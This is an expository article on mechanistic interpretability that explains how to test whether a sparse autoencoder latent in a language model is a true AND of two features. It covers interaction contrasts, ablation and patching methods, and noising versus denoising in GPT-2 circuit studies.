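# Testing whether a composite latent is a true AND by intervening on its constituent features

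## Composite latents and the interventions used to test them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers encode, and one of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent, and researchers usually label it by looking at the text on which it is active. Some labels name two features. For example, a latent that is active on red triangles but not on red squares or blue triangles looks like a logical AND of "red" and "triangle". To test this, an experimenter has to change each feature separately and see how the latent and the model's output respond.

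### The residual stream and the SAE

The activations usually come from the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The residual stream holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds its output to that vector.

Most work on SAEs assumes that a feature, a property of the input such as "this text is French", corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote an activation vector as a bias plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They expected there to be more features than dimensions. This is called superposition, and it can work because each input contains only a few of the features.

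An SAE searches for such a decomposition in two steps. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder computes the activations of the latents from the vector x, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

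loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S measures how active the latents are, often as the sum of their activations (the L1 penalty), and λ sets the weight on S. The resulting activations can be very sparse. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B that has 131,072 latents for a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, with about 32 latents active at a time on average.

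For a latent j, let f_j be its activation and d_j its decoder direction, the column of W_dec that it writes into the reconstruction. The encoder weights that determine when the latent is active are separate from d_j, so a latent can be active only on red triangles even if d_j is the sum of the "red" and "triangle" directions.

### Why one latent may stand for a pair

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes, an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, to contrast two codes. One code has a neuron for every pair of colour and shape. The other has separate neurons for colours and shapes, so a red triangle activates one of each. Olah warns that a linear classifier trained on the first code could predict "red" perfectly well, although that code has no "red" feature.

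A composite latent is active mainly when two simpler features, its constituents A and B, are both present. Here, A is "red" and B is "triangle". The latent is a true AND if the response in question appears when both constituents are present but not when only one is.

An SAE's training loss favors composite latents regardless of what the model computes. Suppose the "red" and "triangle" directions are perpendicular unit vectors, both present at strength one. Two separate latents reconstruct their sum with a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), which lowers the L1 penalty by about 29 percent. Dorrell (2026) generalizes this argument in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* and concludes that, with unlimited latents, a dictionary with one latent for each data point is optimal.

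Real dictionaries are finite, so a latent used for a pair of features can't represent something else. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* works through a case with three features and three latents. If two of the features are common and often occur together, the loss can be lower when the third latent represents their combination and the rare third feature has no latent. This reduction in loss depends on the encoder having inhibitory weights that keep the "red" latent off when the "red triangle" latent is on.

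The pressure does not depend on an L1 term either. Some SAEs instead cap the number of latents that may be active at once, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this case for two latents when only one may be active. When both features are present, a latent for one of them does not reconstruct the other at all, whereas a latent that mixes them in equal parts reconstructs both exactly.

Trained dictionaries contain latents that look composite. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, and found that many directions broke up into interpretable parts. A latent for "Einstein" broke up into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. But the argument from the loss concerns the best possible dictionary, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on synthetic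 data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, some of which occurred only alongside a "parent" feature. In theory, the optimal dictionary merges two such features. None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment contained a merged latent, and neither did any of 3,300 more from a faster version of it. This is weak evidence that training avoids mergers, because none of these SAEs recovered the true features either. A typical feature's best match among the latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7. But the result does mean that the penalty alone is not enough to infer that a particular latent is a merger.

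### Conjunction or merger

Two explanations of the "red triangle" latent therefore remain possible. The conjunction hypothesis is that some layer of the model computes a quantity that is present only when red and triangle occur together, and later layers respond to that quantity. The merger hypothesis is that the residual stream holds separate "red" and "triangle" directions, later layers respond to each separately, and the SAE learned a single latent for the combination because doing so lowered its loss.

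In much of Europe, a red-bordered triangular road sign warns of a hazard, while a red-bordered circular one prohibits something. A model that correctly completes sentences about such signs has to combine colour and shape somewhere. It could do so in the layer under study, in a later one, or by a route that doesn't involve this latent. In a weaker form of the conjunction hypothesis, the residual stream carries a "red triangle" direction, but no later layer responds to it.

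The decoder direction for "Einstein" is close to a sum of simpler directions, but this does not settle whether the latent is a true AND. Being a famous German scientist does not imply a connection to relativity, so the model must treat Einstein as a unit somewhere. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

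### The interventions

An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, and the experimenter compares the output with that of an unedited run. The standard interventions on a single latent all add a multiple of d_j to the residual stream, but they differ in the size and source of that multiple.

| Intervention | Edited activation | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x − f_j d_j | Removes the latent's whole contribution |
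| Mean ablation | x + (m_j − f_j) d_j | Sets the latent to m_j, its average over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | x + (f_j′ − f_j) d_j, repeated for many prompts | Sets the latent to the values f_j′ that it has on other prompts, one at a time |
| Activation patching | x + (f_j′ − f_j) d_j, for one chosen prompt | Carries over the latent's value from a prompt that differs in a known way |
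| Interchange intervention | As in patching | Sets one variable of a causal hypothesis to its value on another input |
| Steering | x + ε d_j | Adds a fixed amount of the direction, whether or not the latent is active |

None of these edits changes the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The same edits can also be applied to a constituent by using the "red" direction in place of d_j. Patching can also replace a whole vector or the output of a whole component.

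The choice of ablation can change the result. Zero is an arbitrary value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zero ablation can push a model far outside its normal range of activations. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to that range, but they delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt mentions something red, mean-ablating the "red" direction removes almost nothing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate insertions. A latent that reaches 10 on one prompt in ten and is otherwise off has a mean of 1, a value it may never take on real text. A later layer with a threshold could respond quite differently to 1 than to a mixture of 0 and 10. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation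 Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, lists the replacement value, the output metric and the reference distribution as choices that change results and that papers often leave implicit.

Activation patching gives finer control over which feature changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the type of question, while copying them from the Italian version of the sentence changes the language and keeps the landmark. Likewise, patching from "blue triangle" into "red triangle" changes only the colour.

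Heimersheim and Nanda treat "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, and the operation is the same. A narrower use of the term comes from work on causal hypotheses. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the experimenter runs a "base" input and fixes chosen variables at the values they would have on a "source" input. The experimenter states beforehand which part of the network represents each variable, and can then check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

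### Why observation cannot decide

Collecting the examples of ordinary text that activate the latent most strongly, or counting how often it is active together with latents for "red" and "triangle", would be much easier than intervening but would not distinguish the two hypotheses. A merged latent with inhibitory encoder weights is active on red triangles and off otherwise, just as a latent for a real conjunction would be, so the top examples are red triangles in either case.

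Guo and colleagues measured how far observation and intervention can diverge for latents in general, without asking whether those latents were composite. They studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks ranging from country capitals to two-digit subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to score and select latents and another 1,755 for evaluation. As a common observational measure, they fitted a linear probe that regresses the correct answer's log-probability on the projection of the last token's activation onto the latent's decoder direction. The slope implies how much the log-probability should change when the activation moves along that direction.

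The implied changes were far too large. For the latents with the steepest slopes, the slope exceeded the measured effect of a small steering step by a median factor of roughly 130 to 400, depending on the model. When the researchers zero-ablated single latents, the probe predicted the sign of the change in 17 to 35 percent of the cases with any effect. A prediction from the model's gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt, got the sign right in 91 to 97 percent. Part of this gap arises because the probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted such predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

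Selecting latents by correlation also worked less well than selecting them by gradient. In all 28 combinations of model and task that Guo and colleagues compared, ablating the gradient-selected set changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating a correlation-selected set of the same size. In an example they chose afterwards, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first by a feature-importance score changed this to 0.353, while removing the latent ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, changed it to 0.403.

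There is a proof that more data of the same kind would not help in general. Natural prompts vary the activations only along certain directions. Two models could agree on every natural prompt and still respond differently when the activations are pushed along a different direction, so no statistic computed from the prompts alone can tell the two models apart. For the "red triangle" latent, ordinary text does not produce runs in which the latent's direction is present while "red" and "triangle" are both absent, or runs in which it is missing while both are present, so an experimenter has to create them.

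Experimenters record two responses when they test a composite latent. One is the latent's own activation, f_j, which they measure by editing "red" or "triangle" in the residual stream and rerunning the encoder. The other is the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of "warning" at the end of a sentence about a road sign. For each response, the interaction contrast compares the joint effect of the constituents with the sum of their separate effects.

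## What an AND predicts and what addition predicts

To calculate the interaction contrast, an experimenter measures one response under four conditions: neither constituent present (Y00), only A (Y10), only B (Y01) and both (Y11). For the "red triangle" latent, the four inputs could mention a blue circle, a red circle, a blue triangle and a red triangle. The latent's activation and the model's behaviour each require a separate set of four measurements.

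The joint effect of the constituents is Y11 − Y00, and their separate effects are Y10 − Y00 and Y01 − Y00. The interaction contrast is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones:

I = (Y11 − Y00) − [(Y10 − Y00) + (Y01 − Y00)] = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

The interaction I also equals (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00), the effect of adding red to a triangle minus the effect of adding red to a circle. If the effects of color and shape add, red makes the same difference to both shapes and I is zero.

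Epidemiologists use the same contrast for pairs of exposures. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) apply it to lung cancer data. The risk was 0.0011 with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.0095 with smoking alone, 0.0067 with asbestos alone and 0.0450 with both. This gives I = 0.0299, a superadditive interaction. A negative I would make it subadditive.

### Truth tables

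If the response runs from 0 to 1, four simple patterns give four different values of I:

| Pattern | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Addition | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR (one but not both) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

These signs hold when effects are counted from the run with neither constituent; counting the damage from ablations of the full run reverses them.

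A positive I is necessary for an AND. If neither constituent does anything alone, then Y10 and Y01 equal Y00, and I equals the whole joint effect, Y11 − Y00. In real measurements the individual effects are never exactly zero, but if each constituent alone raises the response by at most ε, I is still at least Y11 − Y00 − 2ε.

Functions other than AND can also give a positive I. Two constituents allow sixteen truth tables with entries of 0 and 1, and five of them have a positive I. These are AND and four tables with Y00 = 1, such as NOR, which is on only when both constituents are absent and also has I = 1. If an all-or-nothing response is off at baseline, that rules out those four, so a positive I would be enough to identify an AND.

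Activations and log-probabilities are graded, however, so a latent can be superadditive without being a true AND. Suppose the cells are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1. The baseline is zero and I is 0.2, but red alone and triangle alone each produce 40 percent of the full response, so their separate effects add up to 80 percent of the joint effect.

A simple encoder can produce this pattern. Suppose a latent's encoder gives "red" and "triangle" a weight of 0.6 each and has a bias of −0.2. With neither constituent the sum is −0.2, which the encoder sets to 0; with one it is 0.4, and with both it is 1. The interaction comes entirely from replacing −0.2 with 0. If the bias were −0.6 instead, the cells would be 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, which is a true AND. A near-sum and a conjunction can therefore differ only in the size of a bias, and the experimenter can tell them apart by looking at the cells with a single constituent.

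Dividing I by the joint effect roughly measures where a response lies between addition and an AND. The ratio is 0 for addition, 1 for an AND and 0.2 for the cells above. In the lung cancer data it is about 0.68. But the ratio can mislead when the separate effects have opposite signs. For example, the cells 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1 give a ratio of 1, although each constituent alone moves the response by half the joint effect. For an AND, each single-constituent cell has to be near the baseline, not just their average.

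Researchers often treat the pattern of cell values as the interaction. *Some Things You Learn Aren't So* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1995) cites a survey of 551 psychologists in which about a third gave a wrong answer on how to interpret an interaction. The interaction is what remains of each cell after subtracting the overall mean and the average effect of each factor. For an AND, the remainders are +0.25 in the cells where both features are present or both are absent, and −0.25 in the other two. NOR has the same remainders and differs from AND only in the parts that were subtracted.

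Rosnow and Rosenthal recommend testing a predicted pattern with a tailored contrast. In their invented example, which predicts an ordering of four means, the standard interaction test gives F = 5 (p = .04) and the tailored contrast gives F = 27.78 (p < .00008). The tailored contrast for an AND is Y11 minus the average of the other three cells. It can't replace I, because addition also scores high on it. An AND scores 1, addition scores 0.67, and cells of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 score 0.73. The experimenter needs I to rule out addition, and needs the single-constituent cells to rule out a partial sum.

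Averaging over prompts before looking at the cells can hide an AND completely. Averages of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 could come from a response that adds on every prompt, or from one that is an AND on half of the prompts and an OR on the other half.

### Graded forms of AND

The truth table covers only constituents that are fully present or fully absent. An experimenter can also insert "red" at half its usual strength, and "AND" then has more than one reasonable meaning. Let a and b be the doses of the two constituents, where 0 means absent and 1 means the constituent's usual strength when present.

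Fuzzy logic works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* lists three basic continuous forms of conjunction: the product ab, the minimum of a and b, and the thresholded sum max(a + b − 1, 0). Every other continuous form that meets the usual conditions is built from pieces of these three. One of those conditions is that combining a dose a of one constituent with a full dose of the other gives a. The three forms therefore agree when either constituent is at full dose. They also agree when either is absent, so only partial doses of both can distinguish them.

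| Doses (a, b) | Product | Minimum | Thresholded sum | Addition, (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Half doses of both features best separate the minimum, the product and the thresholded sum, because the gaps between minimum and product and between product and thresholded sum are largest there. But half doses do not separate the minimum from addition, and neither does any other pair of equal doses. An experimenter who turns "red" and "triangle" up together therefore sees the same straight line for minimum and addition. Unequal doses, such as 0.75 and 0.25, tell them apart.

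The thresholded sum matters most for SAEs, because an encoder with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes exactly this function. If both doses are 0.5 or lower, the latent stays off and I is zero, so an experimenter who inserts the constituents too weakly would miss a real AND. Doses that are too strong can also mislead. Fuzzy logic has no doses above 1, but steering experiments can easily use them. A double dose of red with no triangle gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, the full response, so the latent appears to require only red. The product and the minimum would stay at zero without a triangle, however strong the dose of red.

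### The interaction contrast in game theory

Cooperative game theory studies how much value a group of players can produce together. A group's Harsanyi dividend is the part of its value that the dividends of its smaller subgroups do not account for. If v(T) is the value that a subgroup T produces alone, the dividend of a group S is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subgroups T of S, including S itself and the empty group.

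With two constituents as the players and the response as the value, w(A, B) is the interaction contrast I. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) applied the dividend to neural networks in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, with the words or image patches of an input as players. To make a word absent, they replace it with a baseline value. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that meaning. So they interpret a dividend as the effect of an AND among the words.

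*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) considers a pure AND, a function whose output rises by c only when every member of a set T is present. The dividend of T is then c, and every other set has a dividend of zero. Two constituents have three dividends, Y10 − Y00, Y01 − Y00 and I, so a pure AND requires the first two to be zero. This is the same condition as before, that each single-constituent cell equals Y00. The cells 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 fail it because the first two dividends are both 0.4, while I is 0.2.

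Ren and colleagues proved that the dividends of their "AND interactions" add up to the network's output on every masked version of an input. This holds for any function, since it rewrites 2ⁿ outputs as 2ⁿ dividends. Even an OR of two features can be written this way, with dividends of 1, 1 and −1. They found empirically that most dividends are close to zero, so 10 to 100 of them were usually enough to approximate the output. Part of that sparsity can come from the baseline values, which they tuned to make the dividends sparser. Their players are pieces of the input, so despite the name, the finding does not show that any latent inside the network computes an AND.

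The size of the AND term also depends on which other terms the explanation allows. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) allows OR terms as well as AND terms. In one example, a language model completes "A red apple falls to the ground because of the pull of" with "gravity", and Zhang and colleagues link this partly to an AND among "red", "apple" and "falls". Before calculating the terms, they have to divide the output into an AND part and an OR part, and any two parts that add up to the output reproduce it exactly. The cells 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 could be 0.4 for red, 0.4 for triangle and 0.2 for an AND, or they could be 0.4 for an OR and 0.6 for an AND. Measuring the same four cells again cannot decide between 0.2 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues choose the division that gives the sparsest interactions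 they can find, which is a preference about explanations. The measure *I* avoids the ambiguity only by convention, because it allows no OR terms.

A separate score for each constituent is even less informative. The Shapley value, a common way of dividing credit for an output among its inputs, splits every dividend equally among the members of its group. Each constituent gets half of 1 under an AND, 0.5 directly under addition, and 1 minus half of 1 under an OR. If the cells are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, each constituent gets 0.4 plus half of 0.2. The result is 0.5 in all four cases, so an experimenter who sees only the Shapley values of "red" and "triangle" cannot tell these patterns apart.

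Some composite latents have three constituents, such as "red", "triangle" and "road sign". The design then has eight cells, and the dividend of all three is

I(A, B, C) = Y111 − Y110 − Y101 − Y011 + Y100 + Y010 + Y001 − Y000

This equals the two-way contrast for A and B with C present, minus the same contrast with C absent. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) define this two-way contrast for SAE latents relative to a background of other latents that they keep or remove. The result can depend on the background. For a latent that activates only when all three constituents are present, the contrast for "red" and "triangle" is 1 in sentences about road signs and 0 elsewhere, so an experimenter who tested only sentences about road signs would mistake it for a two-way AND.

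The sign of the three-way contrast is also less helpful than that of the two-way contrast, because a three-way AND and a three-way OR both give 1 (for OR, 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1). To tell them apart, the experimenter again has to check that the response stays at baseline in every cell where a constituent is missing.

### How much of an AND an additive model explains

A researcher may switch constituents on and off at random instead of measuring four cells, then fit a model that adds their effects and report how much of the variance it explains. This additive model can explain a surprisingly large share of the variance even when the latent is a perfect AND.

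Let A and B equal 1 when the constituent is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose that each is present independently with probability p. The response of a perfect AND is the product AB, which can be written as

AB = p² + p(A − p) + p(B − p) + (A − p)(B − p)

The first three terms are the best additive model, and the last is the interaction. Because A and B are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The two single-constituent terms have a variance of p³(1 − p) each, and the interaction has p²(1 − p)². The total is p²(1 − p²), so the interaction's share is

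p²(1 − p)² / [p²(1 − p²)] = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

| p | Additive model explains | Interaction explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

The response is the same perfect AND in every row, with I = 1, and only the frequency of the constituents changes. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE*, a 2018 paper on Boolean functions in reinforcement learning, makes the general point that such a decomposition depends on the input probabilities as well as the function.

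At p = 0.9 the best additive model is −0.81 + 0.9A + 0.9B. It predicts 0.99 when both constituents are present and 0.09 when only one is, close to the true values of 1 and 0. With neither, it predicts −0.81 instead of 0, but this happens in only 1 percent of runs and hardly affects the fit. A good additive fit therefore does not rule out an AND. This is a particular risk in experiments that ablate only a few features at a time, because p is then high.

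A large interaction share does not establish an AND either, because the share does not show the interaction's sign. At p = 0.5, the share is one third for both AND and OR, and 100 percent for XOR.

The derivation also requires that features occur independently. Ma and colleagues note that the shares lose their meaning when the sampling scheme makes the presence of one feature correlate with that of another. Features are correlated in ordinary text, and the problem is worst for composite latents, because merging features benefits an SAE most when they often occur together. In the extreme case where "red" and "triangle" never occur apart, the data contain only Y00 and Y11, so an additive model fits an AND perfectly.

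Other features further reduce the interaction's share of the variance. Suppose a researcher switches sixteen latents on and off independently with p = 0.5. Fourteen of them each add 1 to the response, and the other two form a perfect AND that also adds 1. The fourteen contribute 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 to the variance, and the AND contributes 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the interaction. The additivity residual, Ma and colleagues' measure of what an additive model leaves unexplained, would therefore be 0.0625 / 3.6875 ≈ 0.017. The four cells for the AND pair, measured with the other fourteen latents held fixed, would still give I = 1.

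## Adding the parts and removing them give opposite signs

An experimenter can fill the four cells by insertion or by removal. Insertion starts from a run with neither constituent, such as a sentence about a blue circle, and adds "red", "triangle" or both. Removal starts from a run with both constituents and takes out one or both. A true AND is superadditive under insertion and subadditive under removal, although the four cells are the same.

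Suppose the "red triangle" latent has an activation of 1 when red and triangle are both present, and 0 in the other three cells. Starting with neither feature, inserting either one alone raises the activation by 0, and inserting both raises it by 1. The joint gain of 1 is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 0 + 0. Starting with both features, removing either one lowers the activation by 1, because neither feature activates the latent alone. Removing both also lowers it by 1, from 1 to 0. The joint drop of 1 is smaller than the sum of the separate drops, 1 + 1.

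The same reversal holds for any four cells. The joint drop minus the sum of the single drops is

(Y11 − Y00) − [(Y11 − Y01) + (Y11 − Y10)] = −Y11 + Y10 + Y01 − Y00 = −I

| Pattern | Gains from inserting A, B, both | Joint gain minus sum | Drops from removing A, B, both | Joint drop minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Addition | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
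| Partial sum (cells 0, 0.4, 0.4, 1) | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | −0.2 |

A researcher who searched for conjunctions by looking for superadditive ablation effects would therefore find redundancy instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) found such effects in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ablating the three heads that mainly supply the name, together with eight backup heads that take over when those three fail, did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations.

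The opposite sign, subadditivity, is just as easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that all 20 pairs of SAE features ablated in a model of gene activity were subadditive, with a median ratio of 0.74 between the joint drop and the sum of the individual drops. The paper calls this redundancy, which fits in that the second ablation adds little after the first. But a pure AND is also subadditive, with a ratio of 0.5, so the ratio alone cannot rule out a conjunction.

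### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can also insert or remove activations. Heimersheim and Nanda start from a clean prompt that produces the behavior and a corrupted prompt that does not. Denoising inserts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising removes clean activations from a run on the clean prompt by replacing them with corrupted ones, which tests whether the clean activations are necessary.

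They illustrate the difference with a component C that computes A AND B. Denoising only A or only B does nothing because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behavior. If C computes A OR B instead, denoising either one restores the behavior, while noising only one does nothing because the other is still clean. A search that only denoises single components would therefore miss both inputs to the AND, and one that only noises them would miss both inputs to the OR.

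In a second invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient.

The neuron is like a composite latent. Its clean value already reflects both words, so copying that value into the corrupted run restores "Prize" whether or not the neuron needed both. To find out which inputs each component depends on, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two more corrupted prompts, one that replaces only "Nobel" and one that replaces only "Peace". Together with the clean prompt and the fully random one, these make up the four-cell design.

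### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the asymmetry between noising and denoising to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They treated the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another, and searched for the circuit, the set of edges that matters for a task. One of their three search methods, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on each edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the output distribution changes by less than a threshold.

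Chen and colleagues ran each search once with noising and once with denoising, then compared the two circuits:

| Edge appears in | Gate |
|---|---|
| Noising circuit only | AND |
| Denoising circuit only | OR |
| Both circuits | ADDER |

ADDER is their name for addition. Adding or removing any part of a sum changes the output, so both searches should find each part.

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component, repeated this 30 times for each receiving component, and measured the change in the output distribution on the IOI task. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. These results match the drops in the table of patterns above. But the check is only partly independent of the sorting. The new evidence comes mainly from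 the second removal, because the noising search had already kept AND edges because removing one had an effect, and dropped OR edges because removing one did not.

The functions of the connected heads provide better support. Earlier work on IOI had labeled many of these heads by function. In the circuits that Chen and colleagues found, AND gates usually combined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, received AND edges from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that copy information from the previous token.

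The set rule's labels depend on how many edges each search keeps, a weakness that Chen and colleagues call misalignment. In the partial sum with cells 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, noising either constituent lowers the response by 0.6, and denoising either one raises it by 0.4. If both searches use a threshold of 0.5, the edges appear only in the noising circuit and count as AND. With a threshold of 0.3, they appear in both circuits and count as ADDER.

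To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues held the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Many ADDER edges were labeled AND when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and many were labeled OR when it was much larger. Misalignment scores were acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, so the researchers used equal sizes throughout.

This choice limits what the counts can show. The noising circuit contains the AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit contains the OR and ADDER edges. If the circuits are the same size, the rule must return as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model computes. For a single composite latent, measuring effect sizes is safer than comparing two lists of edges.

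### The interaction inside activation patching

Noising and denoising the same component give different numbers, and the difference is an interaction contrast. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derived this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* for a component M and its bypass, which is all the information that reaches later layers without passing through M. Every component in a transformer has a bypass because the residual stream runs around it.

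Let the first index of Y show whether M has its clean value, and let the second show whether the bypass does. Y11 is then the clean run and Y00 the corrupted run. Denoising M gives Y10, and noising it gives Y01. The two effects are

denoising effect = Y10 − Y00 = PIE

noising effect = Y11 − Y01 = PIE + INT

PIE stands for pure indirect effect, the effect of M when everything else stays corrupted. INT is what remains:

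INT = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

So INT equals I, with the component and the rest of the model replacing the two constituents. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring importance, and noising always includes INT.

They define a second quantity, xINT, for ablating two components, A and B, in an otherwise clean run. It is the drop from ablating both minus the sum of the drops from ablating each alone, so it equals −I. The same paper therefore uses opposite signs for an AND, with a positive INT when it is between a component and the rest of the model and a negative xINT when it is between two ablated components.

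The size of INT depends on the prompts as well as on the model. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream into the output measure. If Ψ is smooth, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how curved Ψ is, and H̄ is its average over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the effects of the two changes add. It can also be small just because the prompts are very similar.

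Measurements on GPT-2 small fit this. On a subject-verb agreement task where the two prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it replaced all of them. A near-zero interaction measured on two nearly identical prompts is therefore weak evidence for addition. The bound also does not cover an SAE latent's activation, because the encoder has a kink at zero, where it has no finite second derivative.

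On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured effects as changes in the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. They averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. These are two contrasting heads:

| Head | Denoising effect (PIE) | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L5H5 (layer 5, head 5), an induction head | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

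L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but is only twelfth under noising. It can do much of the task when the rest of the model has corrupted input but adds little when the rest has clean input, so it behaves like one side of an OR. L5H5 behaves like one side of an AND, because it does almost nothing alone but matters a great deal in the clean run.

The sign of INT is not enough to tell an AND from other patterns. Two heads that push the model towards the wrong name also have a positive INT, but their denoising effects are about −0.8 and −1.6, so the cell with the component alone is far from baseline. Groups of heads have the same problem. Ablating the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, and ablating all of them lowered it by only 3.68, so the other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit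 is intact but lower it when the circuit is ablated. The resulting xINT of −2.52 has the sign of an AND, but the circuit alone, with the other heads ablated, recovers 2.24 of the 3.68 (3.68 − 1.44), or 61 percent.

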